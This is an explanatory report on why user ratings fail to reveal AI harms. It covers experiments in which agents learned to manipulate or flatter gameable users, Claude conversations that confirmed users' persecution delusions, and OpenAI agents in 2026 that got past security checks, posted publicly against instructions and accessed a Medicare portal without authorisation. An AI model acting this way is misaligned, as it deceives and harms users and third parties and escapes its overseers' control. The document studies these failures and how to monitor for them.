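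In the booking setting, filtering stopped the agent from lying about failed bookings, but the agent then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The judge often missed this, although it could see the tool errors and had been told that hiding them was deceptive. Users might miss it too, because they would discover a false confirmation when no ticket arrived but may never learn that the tool failed if they decide not to travel.

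Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Training often had little effect on the scores even when all users were gameable. When 2% of users in the therapy setting were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety training improved the scores but left the therapy chatbot harmful. General tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. A developer can test on conversations like those used in training, but outsiders usually don't have access to them.

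The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked the trained therapy chatbot to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

### What later simulations found

The original experiment made manipulation easy. The booking tool kept failing, risky choices led to good experiences, and the simulated users were a small model whose quirks the agent could exploit. The researchers tested the 2% case only in the therapy setting. They argue that the experiment shows manipulation could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

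Eshuijs and colleagues repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, making half of the users gameable. They measured how much more harmful each model was with gameable users than with others. This gap tended to shrink with model size in the therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84) and grow in the risky-advice and political settings (0.81 and 0.72).

The difference seems to depend on the cues. Larger models were more careful when they were instructed to act as therapists and the notes explicitly said that a user was vulnerable. But they were also better at detecting when a user's writing style suggested a wish for approval. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training had large gaps in therapy, while safety-trained models of the same size did not, so the protection there came from safety training rather than size. Most safety benchmarks, run before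 this training, didn't predict the gap. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it for risky advice but not for therapy.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested what happens when the model can't see which users want approval. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then gave it 1,000 disputes from Reddit, where the community had blamed the writer in half the cases. Before this training, the model sided with about 34% of the writers the community had blamed. Each 10-point increase in the share of approval-seekers during training raised that figure by 3 to 4 points.

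The model could still distinguish the two kinds of dispute, but it sided with everyone more readily. Asking for honesty made almost no difference. The rate at which the model sided with writers at fault rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 when they didn't. When Zhang and colleagues instead told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly adjusted its answers to that wish. It sided with at least 96% of users who wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest.

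These results qualify the earlier one. A model has more opportunity to target users if the product stores notes about them, while a product that reveals little about its users may spread the harm to people who never rewarded it. Harm that spreads this way is easier to find in a random sample if the effect is large. The lowest share that Zhang and colleagues tested, apart from zero, was 12%. If the trend continued down to 2%, the model would side with writers at fault less than one percentage point more often. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) likewise found that the same model became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of simulated users gave biased feedback.

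### Evidence from real users

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the closest live test of such targeting. Each version of the chatbot received at least a million prompts. Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of conversation and found that hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. These are the first places to look for targeting, but the breakdown doesn't show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

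Meta's results also show that simulations can get side effects wrong. In the therapy and risky-advice simulations, Eshuijs and colleagues found that replies containing questions earned higher ratings. But Meta's heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, probably because people often give a heart as they end a conversation.

Wen and colleagues' evaluators were real people, but the model knew nothing about them, so it couldn't single out individuals. People who use a chatbot for their own problems reveal much more about themselves.

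Another experiment, by Sabour and colleagues, gave GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they rated the advisers as helpful. The manipulation came from instructions rather than training on feedback, but it shows that people may give good ratings to an adviser that has manipulated them.

### Comparing the same request from different users

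A developer can test for targeting by sending the same request with different information about the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with 15 models and 540 everyday decisions. They wrote pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They told each model to promote an option it wouldn't otherwise have recommended, and measured how often it used the customer's situation as a reason to accept that option.

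With the old and new versions of an agent in place of the different instructions, their measure becomes:

targeting = (new − old, vulnerable users) − (new − old, other users)

The measure is the change in the rate of harmful replies to vulnerable users minus the change for other users. If the rate rises from 2% to 42% for vulnerable users and stays at 1% for others, the measure is 40 percentage points. If it rises from 2% to 12% for vulnerable users and from 1% to 11% for others, the measure is zero, although the agent has become more harmful to both groups. The developer therefore needs to examine both changes as well as the difference between them.

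Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or money problems to promote the option. Across the nine open models, such replies were 6.7 points more common when the customer mentioned distress than when the matching message was calm, and 10.4 points more common when the customer mentioned money problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini gave such replies less often when customers mentioned money problems, so targeting isn't inevitable. These results show that recent models can target vulnerable people when told to sell something, but not that training on ratings would cause it.

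Detecting this manipulation from a single conversation is hard. Without special training, LLM judges identified exploitative replies with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. A model trained to detect them reached 83% when it read both the customer's message and the reply. The message matters because the same sentence can exploit one customer and be harmless to another.

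A developer can also test the reward model before using it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) kept replies the same and changed only the description of the user. One reward model scored the replies most favourably when the user was described as distressed, and another scored them least favourably. If a reward model scores encouragement of a harmful plan higher when the user is gullible, training on it will create an incentive to target gullible users.

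Test cases can come from real requests. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) replayed ChatGPT users' requests under different names. A language model compared the replies and found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs overall. This average hid a rate above 2% for one older model when users asked for a story. The researchers could replay only the first message of a conversation, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A model that takes several messages to identify gameable users could therefore pass this test.

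The developer also has to choose which groups to compare, and few would think to group users by favourite colour. The developer can instead have an LLM judge look for harmful replies first, then check which recorded user features predict them. Testing many features produces false alarms, but the developer can test each suspected feature by replaying requests with only that feature changed.

Privacy limits how much of this a developer can do with real conversations. Eloundou and colleagues removed personal information, used a language model to produce aggregate figures, and showed human raters only conversations from public datasets. The raters therefore couldn't check the private conversations directly, and people may be less likely to discuss an addiction in a conversation that will become public. Labelling real users as gullible or distressed would also create a sensitive record, which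 the agent could use to target them if it had access. Invented profiles avoid these problems but contain only the cues the developer thought to include.

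## Claude conversations: rare harms that users rate well

Experiments with simulated users can't show how often a chatbot harms real people who then rate it well. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related harms in about 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website. Severe cases of each kind of harm appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, users were more likely to give a thumbs-up when the potential for harm was moderate or severe.

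### Three kinds of distortion

The study is about disempowerment, which happens when a conversation makes a user's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really theirs, or leads them to act against their own values. For example, if someone asks Claude whether their partner is manipulative, Claude could confirm the suspicion without good evidence, tell the user what to care about in a relationship, or write a confrontational message that the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

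A transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values or what they did afterward. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They counted signs of actual harm separately.

Nobody read the 1.5 million conversations, which took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each for all three kinds of distortion, from none to severe. It also described the behaviour it found, and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of similar descriptions. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

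| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

For beliefs, the severity level depends mainly on what Claude does. Leaving a minor error uncorrected is mild, and confirming a delusion is severe. For actions, it depends more on how much the user delegates. Regularly asking what to do about significant decisions counts as moderate, but a severe case requires handing over many decisions in several areas of life. This helps explain why action distortion is the most common kind at the moderate level and the rarest at the severe level.

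In one group of severe cases, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user. It used words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The user usually asked for confirmation, received it, and built a larger theory on it, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Claude rarely invented the false belief.

Moderate or severe potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. It was also more common among users who were in distress or dependent on Claude. In about one in 300 conversations, the user showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

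### Signs of actual harm

When a conversation had moderate or severe potential for distortion, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had taken effect, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. It found signs of distorted beliefs in roughly 720 conversations, which is 0.048% of all conversations and 10% of those with moderate or severe potential for belief distortion. It found signs of distorted actions in roughly 270, which is 0.018% of all conversations and 2% of those with moderate or severe potential for action distortion. It found no signs of distorted value judgements.

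After adopting false beliefs, people cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the beliefs when the conversation ended. People who sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These counts probably miss many cases, because they only include those where the user mentions the consequence in the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell Claude. The counts may also include harm that Claude didn't cause, since a user may have held the belief, or decided to end the relationship, before asking.

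### How users rated the conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps those that users rate for longer. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users had given a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. Approval in the flagged conversations compares with that baseline as follows:

| Distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it took effect |
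|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgements | Above baseline | Substantially below |
| Actions | Above baseline | Substantially below |

According to Anthropic's summary, users tend to rate these conversations poorly once they seem to have acted on them. The exception is users who adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. They still rated the conversation well, presumably because they thought Claude had helped them discover the truth.

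The low ratings for actions result partly from how the study defines a harmful action. The classifier uses regret as one of its main signs of harm, so it selects users who are already unhappy. It might miss a user who sent an unsuitable message and was pleased with it. The low ratings therefore don't show that people generally recognise a distorted action once they have taken it.

The result for value judgements is weaker still. The researchers found no confirmed example of this kind while developing the classifier, and it flagged none in the 1.5 million conversations. It must have flagged some of the rated conversations, because the researchers report an approval rate for them, but those flags may be mistakes.

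Timing could also explain part of the higher approval. The study compares flagged conversations from the whole period with a single baseline, but approval averaged about 78% up to May 2025 and 83% afterwards. Moderate and severe potential also became more common over that time, so flagged conversations come disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall. If the flagged share doubled after May, approval in flagged conversations would be 80.7%, nearly a point above the baseline, even if users had no preference for them. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations from the same month would remove the problem. Sharma and colleagues did check for differences between subjects and found the same pattern in all of them.

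The raters were also self-selected. Anthropic expects people to rate conversations that were unusually helpful or unusually bad, so the sample probably contains too many of both. Each user rated only the conversation they had, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious Claude. The experiments on sycophantic answers described earlier are better evidence on that point because they randomly assigned people to different chatbots.

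Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose. Approval also rose, from 75.7% to 83.7%, so Anthropic could not see the problem in the ratings. Sharma and colleagues can't say why the share of these conversations rose. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have left fewer ordinary failures to complain about, which would make the remaining problems a larger share of the sample.

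### What a preference model rewards

If users approve of these conversations, a model trained to predict human preferences may score them highly too. Anthropic calls such a model a preference model, and the first section called it a reward model. Sharma and colleagues tested one the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers had Opus write 3,600 conversations that ended with an opportunity for a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 in which a model instructed to give such replies did so most often. Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each conversation, and Opus judged which ones supported disempowerment. For each conversation, the researchers took N of the replies and selected the one that the preference model scored highest. In this method, called best-of-N sampling, a larger N selects more strongly for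 whatever the preference model favours.

Suppose that 40% of the replies to a request are disempowering, and that a preference model picks the highest-scoring reply from a batch of eight. If the model always scores disempowering replies below the others, it will pick one only when all eight are disempowering, which happens 0.07% of the time (0.4⁸). If it always scores them above the others, it will pick one whenever the batch contains any, which happens 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸). If its scores are unrelated to disempowerment, it will pick one 40% of the time.

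Anthropic's preference model behaved much like the indifferent one, in that stronger selection didn't change the rate much. So it didn't reproduce the preference that appears in the raw ratings, but it offered little protection either. The average may hide opposite preferences on different requests. The judge also sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and such random errors would make a moderate preference harder to detect.

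The study's examples show how small the difference can be between a disempowering reply and one that isn't. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks Claude to "just decide for me". The reply that Opus judged disempowering tells the user to eat, take a ten-minute break and then work for 45 minutes. The other reply also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply a 73% chance that people would choose the first.

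Many people would choose to defer to someone else even after careful thought. Sharma and colleagues accept that high ratings may reflect this lasting wish rather than a short-sighted preference. They compare it to patients' reasonable reliance on doctors, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Their concern is whether it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with the person's values.

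Deference better explains the case of the tired user than that of the person whom Claude encouraged to believe in a conspiracy. People who want advice usually want it to be accurate. For cases between these two, a developer could ask users for a second rating some weeks later, as in Liang and colleagues' shopping study.

### How reliable the rates are

Opus's ratings matched a human labeller's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. That is good agreement for such a subjective task, but the test used only 50 conversations, each with seven ratings. Checking the ratings for very rare categories would require a much larger test.

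The study found severe potential for action distortion in about 250 conversations, or 1 in 6,000. If Opus wrongly rated just 0.23% of the 110,233 conversations it examined as severe, its errors would account for all 250. A test on 50 conversations would usually contain no such error, so it can't rule out that error rate. Many of the summaries describe extreme behaviour, so it's unlikely that most severe cases are mistakes. But the study also found that summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. The classifier flagged some users for treating Claude as their master when they had told Claude to call them master.

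The method also misses some cases. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku's initial screening discarded about 12% of those in which Opus would have found moderate or severe potential. Because Opus examined each conversation separately, the study could also miss a user who returns every day with another small decision. Anthropic acknowledges a similar weakness in its safeguards, which mainly check individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

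The rates are for one week on Claude's consumer website. Other chatbots have different users and respond differently to the same requests, so their rates could be much higher or lower.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, a random sample of n conversations misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one case, the developer needs:

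n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

At 1 in 6,000, this comes to about 18,000 conversations. If users rate 5% of conversations and the affected users are as likely to rate as anyone else, it takes about 360,000 conversations to collect 18,000 rated ones. Any harmful conversation among them will probably have a thumbs-up, so the developer also has to read it to notice the harm.

Finding one case doesn't show whether a new version is worse. By the formula in the Claude Code section, the developer needs about 141,000 conversations per version to detect a doubling in the rate from 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 3,000, and has to classify every one correctly. If only rated conversations are available, each version needs about 2.8 million conversations in total to yield enough rated ones.

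A rate this low still affects many people when the service is large. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a week would have about 16,700 severe cases of action distortion. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, out of 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for belief distortion. Even if all 16,700 action distortion cases got a thumbs-down, when 80% would otherwise have got a thumbs-up, average approval would fall by just over 0.01 percentage points.

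### Classifiers over live traffic

A developer can avoid depending on ratings by running a classifier over all conversations or a large random sample, as Sharma and colleagues did. Screening the conversations with a cheap model first makes this affordable. In their study, Haiku discarded more than 92% of the conversations, and severe action distortion appeared in about one in 440 of the rest. A random sample would therefore need about 1,300 screened conversations, rather than 18,000 unscreened ones, to have a 95% chance of including a case.

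False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the 16,700 weekly cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other conversations. It would flag about 15,000 real cases and 100,000 false ones, so only 13% of its flags would be correct. A second classifier that removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the real ones would raise that share to about 93%. This assumes the two classifiers make independent mistakes, but two models from the same family may misread the same conversations, for example by mistaking a novelist's dialogue for a real conspiracy theory.

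False alarms also make versions harder to compare. With the first classifier alone, the developer would need about 850,000 conversations per version to detect the same doubling, six times as many as with a perfect classifier.

A classifier also needs a definition of the failure. To write their definitions, Sharma and colleagues first asked a language model to summarise rated conversations, focusing on the relationship between Claude and the user. They then grouped the summaries and used the groups, along with their own reasoning, to define the categories. Pressing either thumbs button shares the full conversation with Anthropic, so even a mistaken thumbs-up can provide an example of harm.

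### Tests built from past conversations

Classifiers over live traffic find harm only after it has reached users. A production evaluation is an offline test, built from past traffic, that lets the developer examine a new version before release. The developer takes a stored conversation, removes the last reply, has the new version write a replacement, and grades both replies. Eloundou and colleagues used a form of this method when they replayed ChatGPT users' requests under different names.

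The developer can fill such a test with conversations in which a failure is likely, so it needs far fewer conversations. Suppose users in these conversations ask Claude to confirm a suspicion about somebody they know. If the current version confirms too readily in 20% of them and the new one in 30%, about 290 conversations per version are enough to detect the difference, as in the audit example for long tasks. Because the requests come from real people, they may also contain combinations that nobody at the company would have invented, and they give the new version fewer clues that it is in a test.

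But a test built from selected conversations can't be used to estimate how often the failure will occur in ordinary use. The developer also needs a random sample of traffic to measure how common such conversations are. The test covers only the kinds of request that past users made, and users may make different ones of a new version with better memory or more tools.

Long conversations are harder to replay than single requests. Most conversations with potential belief distortion became worse as they went on, with each confirmation leading to a larger claim. If the developer replaces only the last reply, the new version responds to a history that the old version helped create. It may agree because the earlier replies did, although it would have expressed doubt at the start. Or it may give a sensible last reply to a user whom it would have misled in some other way. To see how the new version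 would behave, the developer has to let it conduct the whole conversation, which requires a simulated user and has the problems described in the customer-service section. With an agent, the developer also has to restore the files and databases to their earlier state.

The privacy limits on replaying real requests apply here too, and removing names doesn't always make a detailed account of a divorce anonymous.

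### Forecasts from small tests

Some failures are so rare that even a large set of stored conversations may contain none. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate whether such failures will appear at a scale the developer hasn't tested. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour in question, instead of recording whether the model misbehaves on a single attempt.

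A model may have a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions in response to one query and a one-in-ten chance in response to another. A small test probably contains no query of the second kind, but it shows how quickly the highest probability rises as the number of queries grows. Suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, the highest among 10 million queries will be one in ten. An ordinary test, with one reply to each of the same 10,000 queries, would almost certainly have found no dangerous instructions.

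Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities follow a predictable trend. Their forecasts worked for several kinds of behaviour, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and seeking power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. To stay within that range, a developer that expects 100 million queries a week needs to test at least 100,000.

The forecast depends on the test queries resembling the ones users will send. If a new group of users arrives, or someone publishes a prompt that reliably causes the failure, the trend from earlier queries may no longer apply. The developer also has to measure very small probabilities. This is practical for a specific harmful reply, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the developer can multiply the probabilities of the words in that reply. It is much harder for a behavior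 such as encouraging a delusion, which can be worded in too many ways to list. The developer would have to generate many replies to each query and have a classifier grade them, and a classifier that makes one error in 1,000 is too inaccurate to measure a probability of one in a million.

The method is also harder to apply to a conversation of 50 exchanges than to a single query. In the persecution cases, the user's later messages depended on Claude's earlier replies, so the developer would need to estimate how both sides of the conversation were likely to develop.

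## OpenAI's agents in 2026: unauthorised actions outside the user's view

The distortions in the Claude study mainly affected users, but agents that use tools can also harm other people. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber-security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list while working on a user's request. This achieved what the user wanted, but the user hadn't explicitly approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. The customer who lost their place couldn't rate the agent, and the user had little reason to rate it poorly.

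OpenAI disclosed two incidents in 2026 in which its models got past restrictions without permission. Neither model was available to customers, so no customer ratings exist, but both were doing the kind of work that users give to agents.

### A public post against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, and a limited group inside OpenAI was using it under monitoring.

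In an internal evaluation, an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then opened a public pull request. OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 made while another company was testing that model.

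The other entrants gained from this mistake, and OpenAI lost control over what it published. In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions privately and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a security check blocked its first attempt, it worked around the check. It said that it was doing this, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning.

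OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these. In its account, published on 20 July 2026, it said it had restored limited access several weeks earlier, but it didn't date the incidents or the pause. It credited limited, monitored use with revealing the problems but didn't say whether an employee or an automated alert noticed them first.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened during internal training and evaluation. The model was experimental, was not intended for release, and ran without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement.

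OpenAI had asked the model to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding the figure, it found a way into the portal, ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records. The company's first email to the Australian authorities said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

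Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents that a minister released in parliament on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time, which puts the intrusion on 19 June rather than 18 June:

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 |
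| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 19 September | 92 |
| The prime minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because its agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. After that break-in, OpenAI began to search its records of earlier training and evaluation for other victims. The record of the Medicare intrusion had existed since June, but OpenAI didn't identify it for nearly eight weeks. The Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had failed to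 detect it.

### Why a rating would not register the action

Suppose a health researcher gives a released agent the same question about skin medicines. If the agent takes the figure from a non-public file, the researcher receives an answer and may never learn how the agent got it. If the agent respects the restriction and reports that it couldn't find the figure, the researcher is disappointed. OpenAI says its earlier models usually stopped at such restrictions and returned to the user. A version that keeps going will seem better to many users.

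In a hypothetical comparison, two versions of an agent each complete 60% of tasks by permitted means. The first stops when those means fail. The second gets past a restriction in half of the remaining cases, so it completes 80% of tasks, a quarter of them improperly. If users approve of 90% of completed tasks and 30% of uncompleted ones, the first version has an approval rate of 66% and the second 78%. By the formula in the Claude Code section, the second would reliably win an A/B test with about 220 ratings per version. If the developer also trains on the ratings, the training will reward the agent for getting past restrictions.

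Some users would object if they knew, if only because someone might blame them for what their agent did. In this example, users approve of an improper success 90% of the time when they don't discover the intrusion. Even if users who discover it always disapprove, the intrusion earns more approval than an honest failure unless they discover it in more than two thirds of cases. A programmer whose agent weakened a test may eventually run into the bug, but the researcher with the skin-medicine figure will never suffer from the intrusion and so has no comparable reason to find out about it.

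The messages from the model that tried to retrieve private solutions told its user about the attempt, but users often don't read through hours of an agent's work (see the section on long tasks). Those who do may see the workaround as resourceful.

The people affected could report some of the actions that users don't see, but Services Australia didn't know about the intrusion until OpenAI told it, and a customer whose name disappears from a waiting list may assume the business made an error. Those who do complain may go to the business or the website rather than the agent's developer.

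Like the satisfied researcher, an automatic grader that checks only the final answer can miss unauthorised actions the agent took to reach it. Developers who rely on such graders can therefore miss these actions during training and testing too.

### Reviewing the whole sequence of actions

Many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI found this insufficient for long tasks, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Coding agents routinely open pull requests, for example, but doing so in the speedrun was a violation because OpenAI had told the model to post only to Slack. A reviewer needed to see both the instruction and the action to recognise the violation.

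Before restoring access, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also turned the incidents into offline evaluations and made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better.

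To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again. OpenAI reports, without giving counts, that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and it judged all those they missed to be low-severity. It also notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same behaviour in a replay, so some situations may have tested the monitor less than they appeared to. Since OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these incidents, the test probably overstates how well they would handle new ones.

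The missed actions weren't all trivial. In one, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to connect to some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. If OpenAI rated severity by what happened rather than what could have happened, the monitor looked better because these actions happened to fail.

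An earlier OpenAI system can be compared more directly with user feedback. In March 2026, the company reported on five months of automated monitoring of coding agents used by its own employees. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories and flagged every interaction that these users had separately reported, along with others they hadn't.

This is good evidence that monitoring adds something to user reports, but weaker evidence that the monitor catches nearly everything. If employees had reported 30 incidents, a monitor that misses 10% of incidents would still have a 4% chance of flagging all 30. Employees can only report what they see, and the monitor may do worse on actions that are hard for people to notice, which is where monitoring is most needed.

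### False alarms and who receives them

About 1,000 conversations in those five months triggered alerts of moderate severity. That is about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one. Many of these alerts came from employees who were deliberately testing the agents, and the count doesn't show how many were mistaken. No conversation from real use triggered an alert of the highest severity.

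OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the monitor on its long-running model either. It calls the first version "deliberately conservative" and says it has kept tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The rate matters more as tasks get longer. If a control checks every action and wrongly stops one harmless action in 1,000, it will interrupt about 39% of harmless 500-action sessions. A monitor with the same error rate that judges the trajectory at ten points will interrupt about 1% of them. But each of its judgements is harder, so its error rate may be higher, and an agent can do a lot of damage between checks.

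When the long-running model's monitor raises a false alarm, the user can let the session continue. Leaving this decision to the user makes sense if the agent is about to delete the user's own files, but less so if it is about to take another customer's place, because the user would benefit while someone else was harmed. Alerts about harm to third parties should therefore also go to someone other than the user. In the system OpenAI described in March, they went to the company's safety and security teams.

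After the Medicare incident, OpenAI said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. The company also blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, where models now work from stored copies of web pages. Many deployed agents need live access. An agent that books flights, for example, has to reach the airline's website. Controlling these agents depends more on monitoring and on limiting what they can do at each site.

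Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said real-time alarms had allowed the company to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That would be a great improvement on the Medicare case. But the New South Wales incidents that OpenAI has described date from June, and the company found them by reviewing old records, so it isn't clear which access he meant.

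### Searching old records

Developers can search stored trajectories for kinds of failure they didn't know about when the agent acted, but the search can be expensive. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to examine 50 petabytes of data, with AI doing much of the reading, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the search would go back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

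Reviewing a random sample of these billions of runs would take less work but would probably miss most of the victims. Each intrusion may affect a different organisation, so finding one doesn't help the other victims.

By October, the search had identified more Australian cases. TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* describes access to non-public bushfire data held by New South Wales, the sixth Australian government body that OpenAI had notified. OpenAI blamed the delay on the amount of data. Infobae reports that Anthropic also reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face intrusion and found no similar cases involving Australian sites.

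### Telling the people affected

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October. The company prefers to send a notice whenever its models' activity reveals a possible weakness, even if it's unclear whether the information was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't confirm a breach. In the case of Victoria's health department, for example, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics, and OpenAI says the agency's own policies determine whether they should have been able to. A monitor can identify what an agent retrieved by reading its trajectory, but it usually can't determine what the website's owner intended to allow.

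The owner can settle that question only if the developer tells them. OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to an address for tip-offs from the public, about a month after its security team documented the incident. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the text as saying that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including of misaligned behaviour. Infobae describes the recommendations more strongly, as making it compulsory for AI companies to report such behaviour immediately. OpenAI says it would support mandatory disclosure. The government hasn't yet set deadlines or penalties, or defined when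 a model counts as out of control. A narrow definition could exclude the case of the customer who lost a place on a waiting list.
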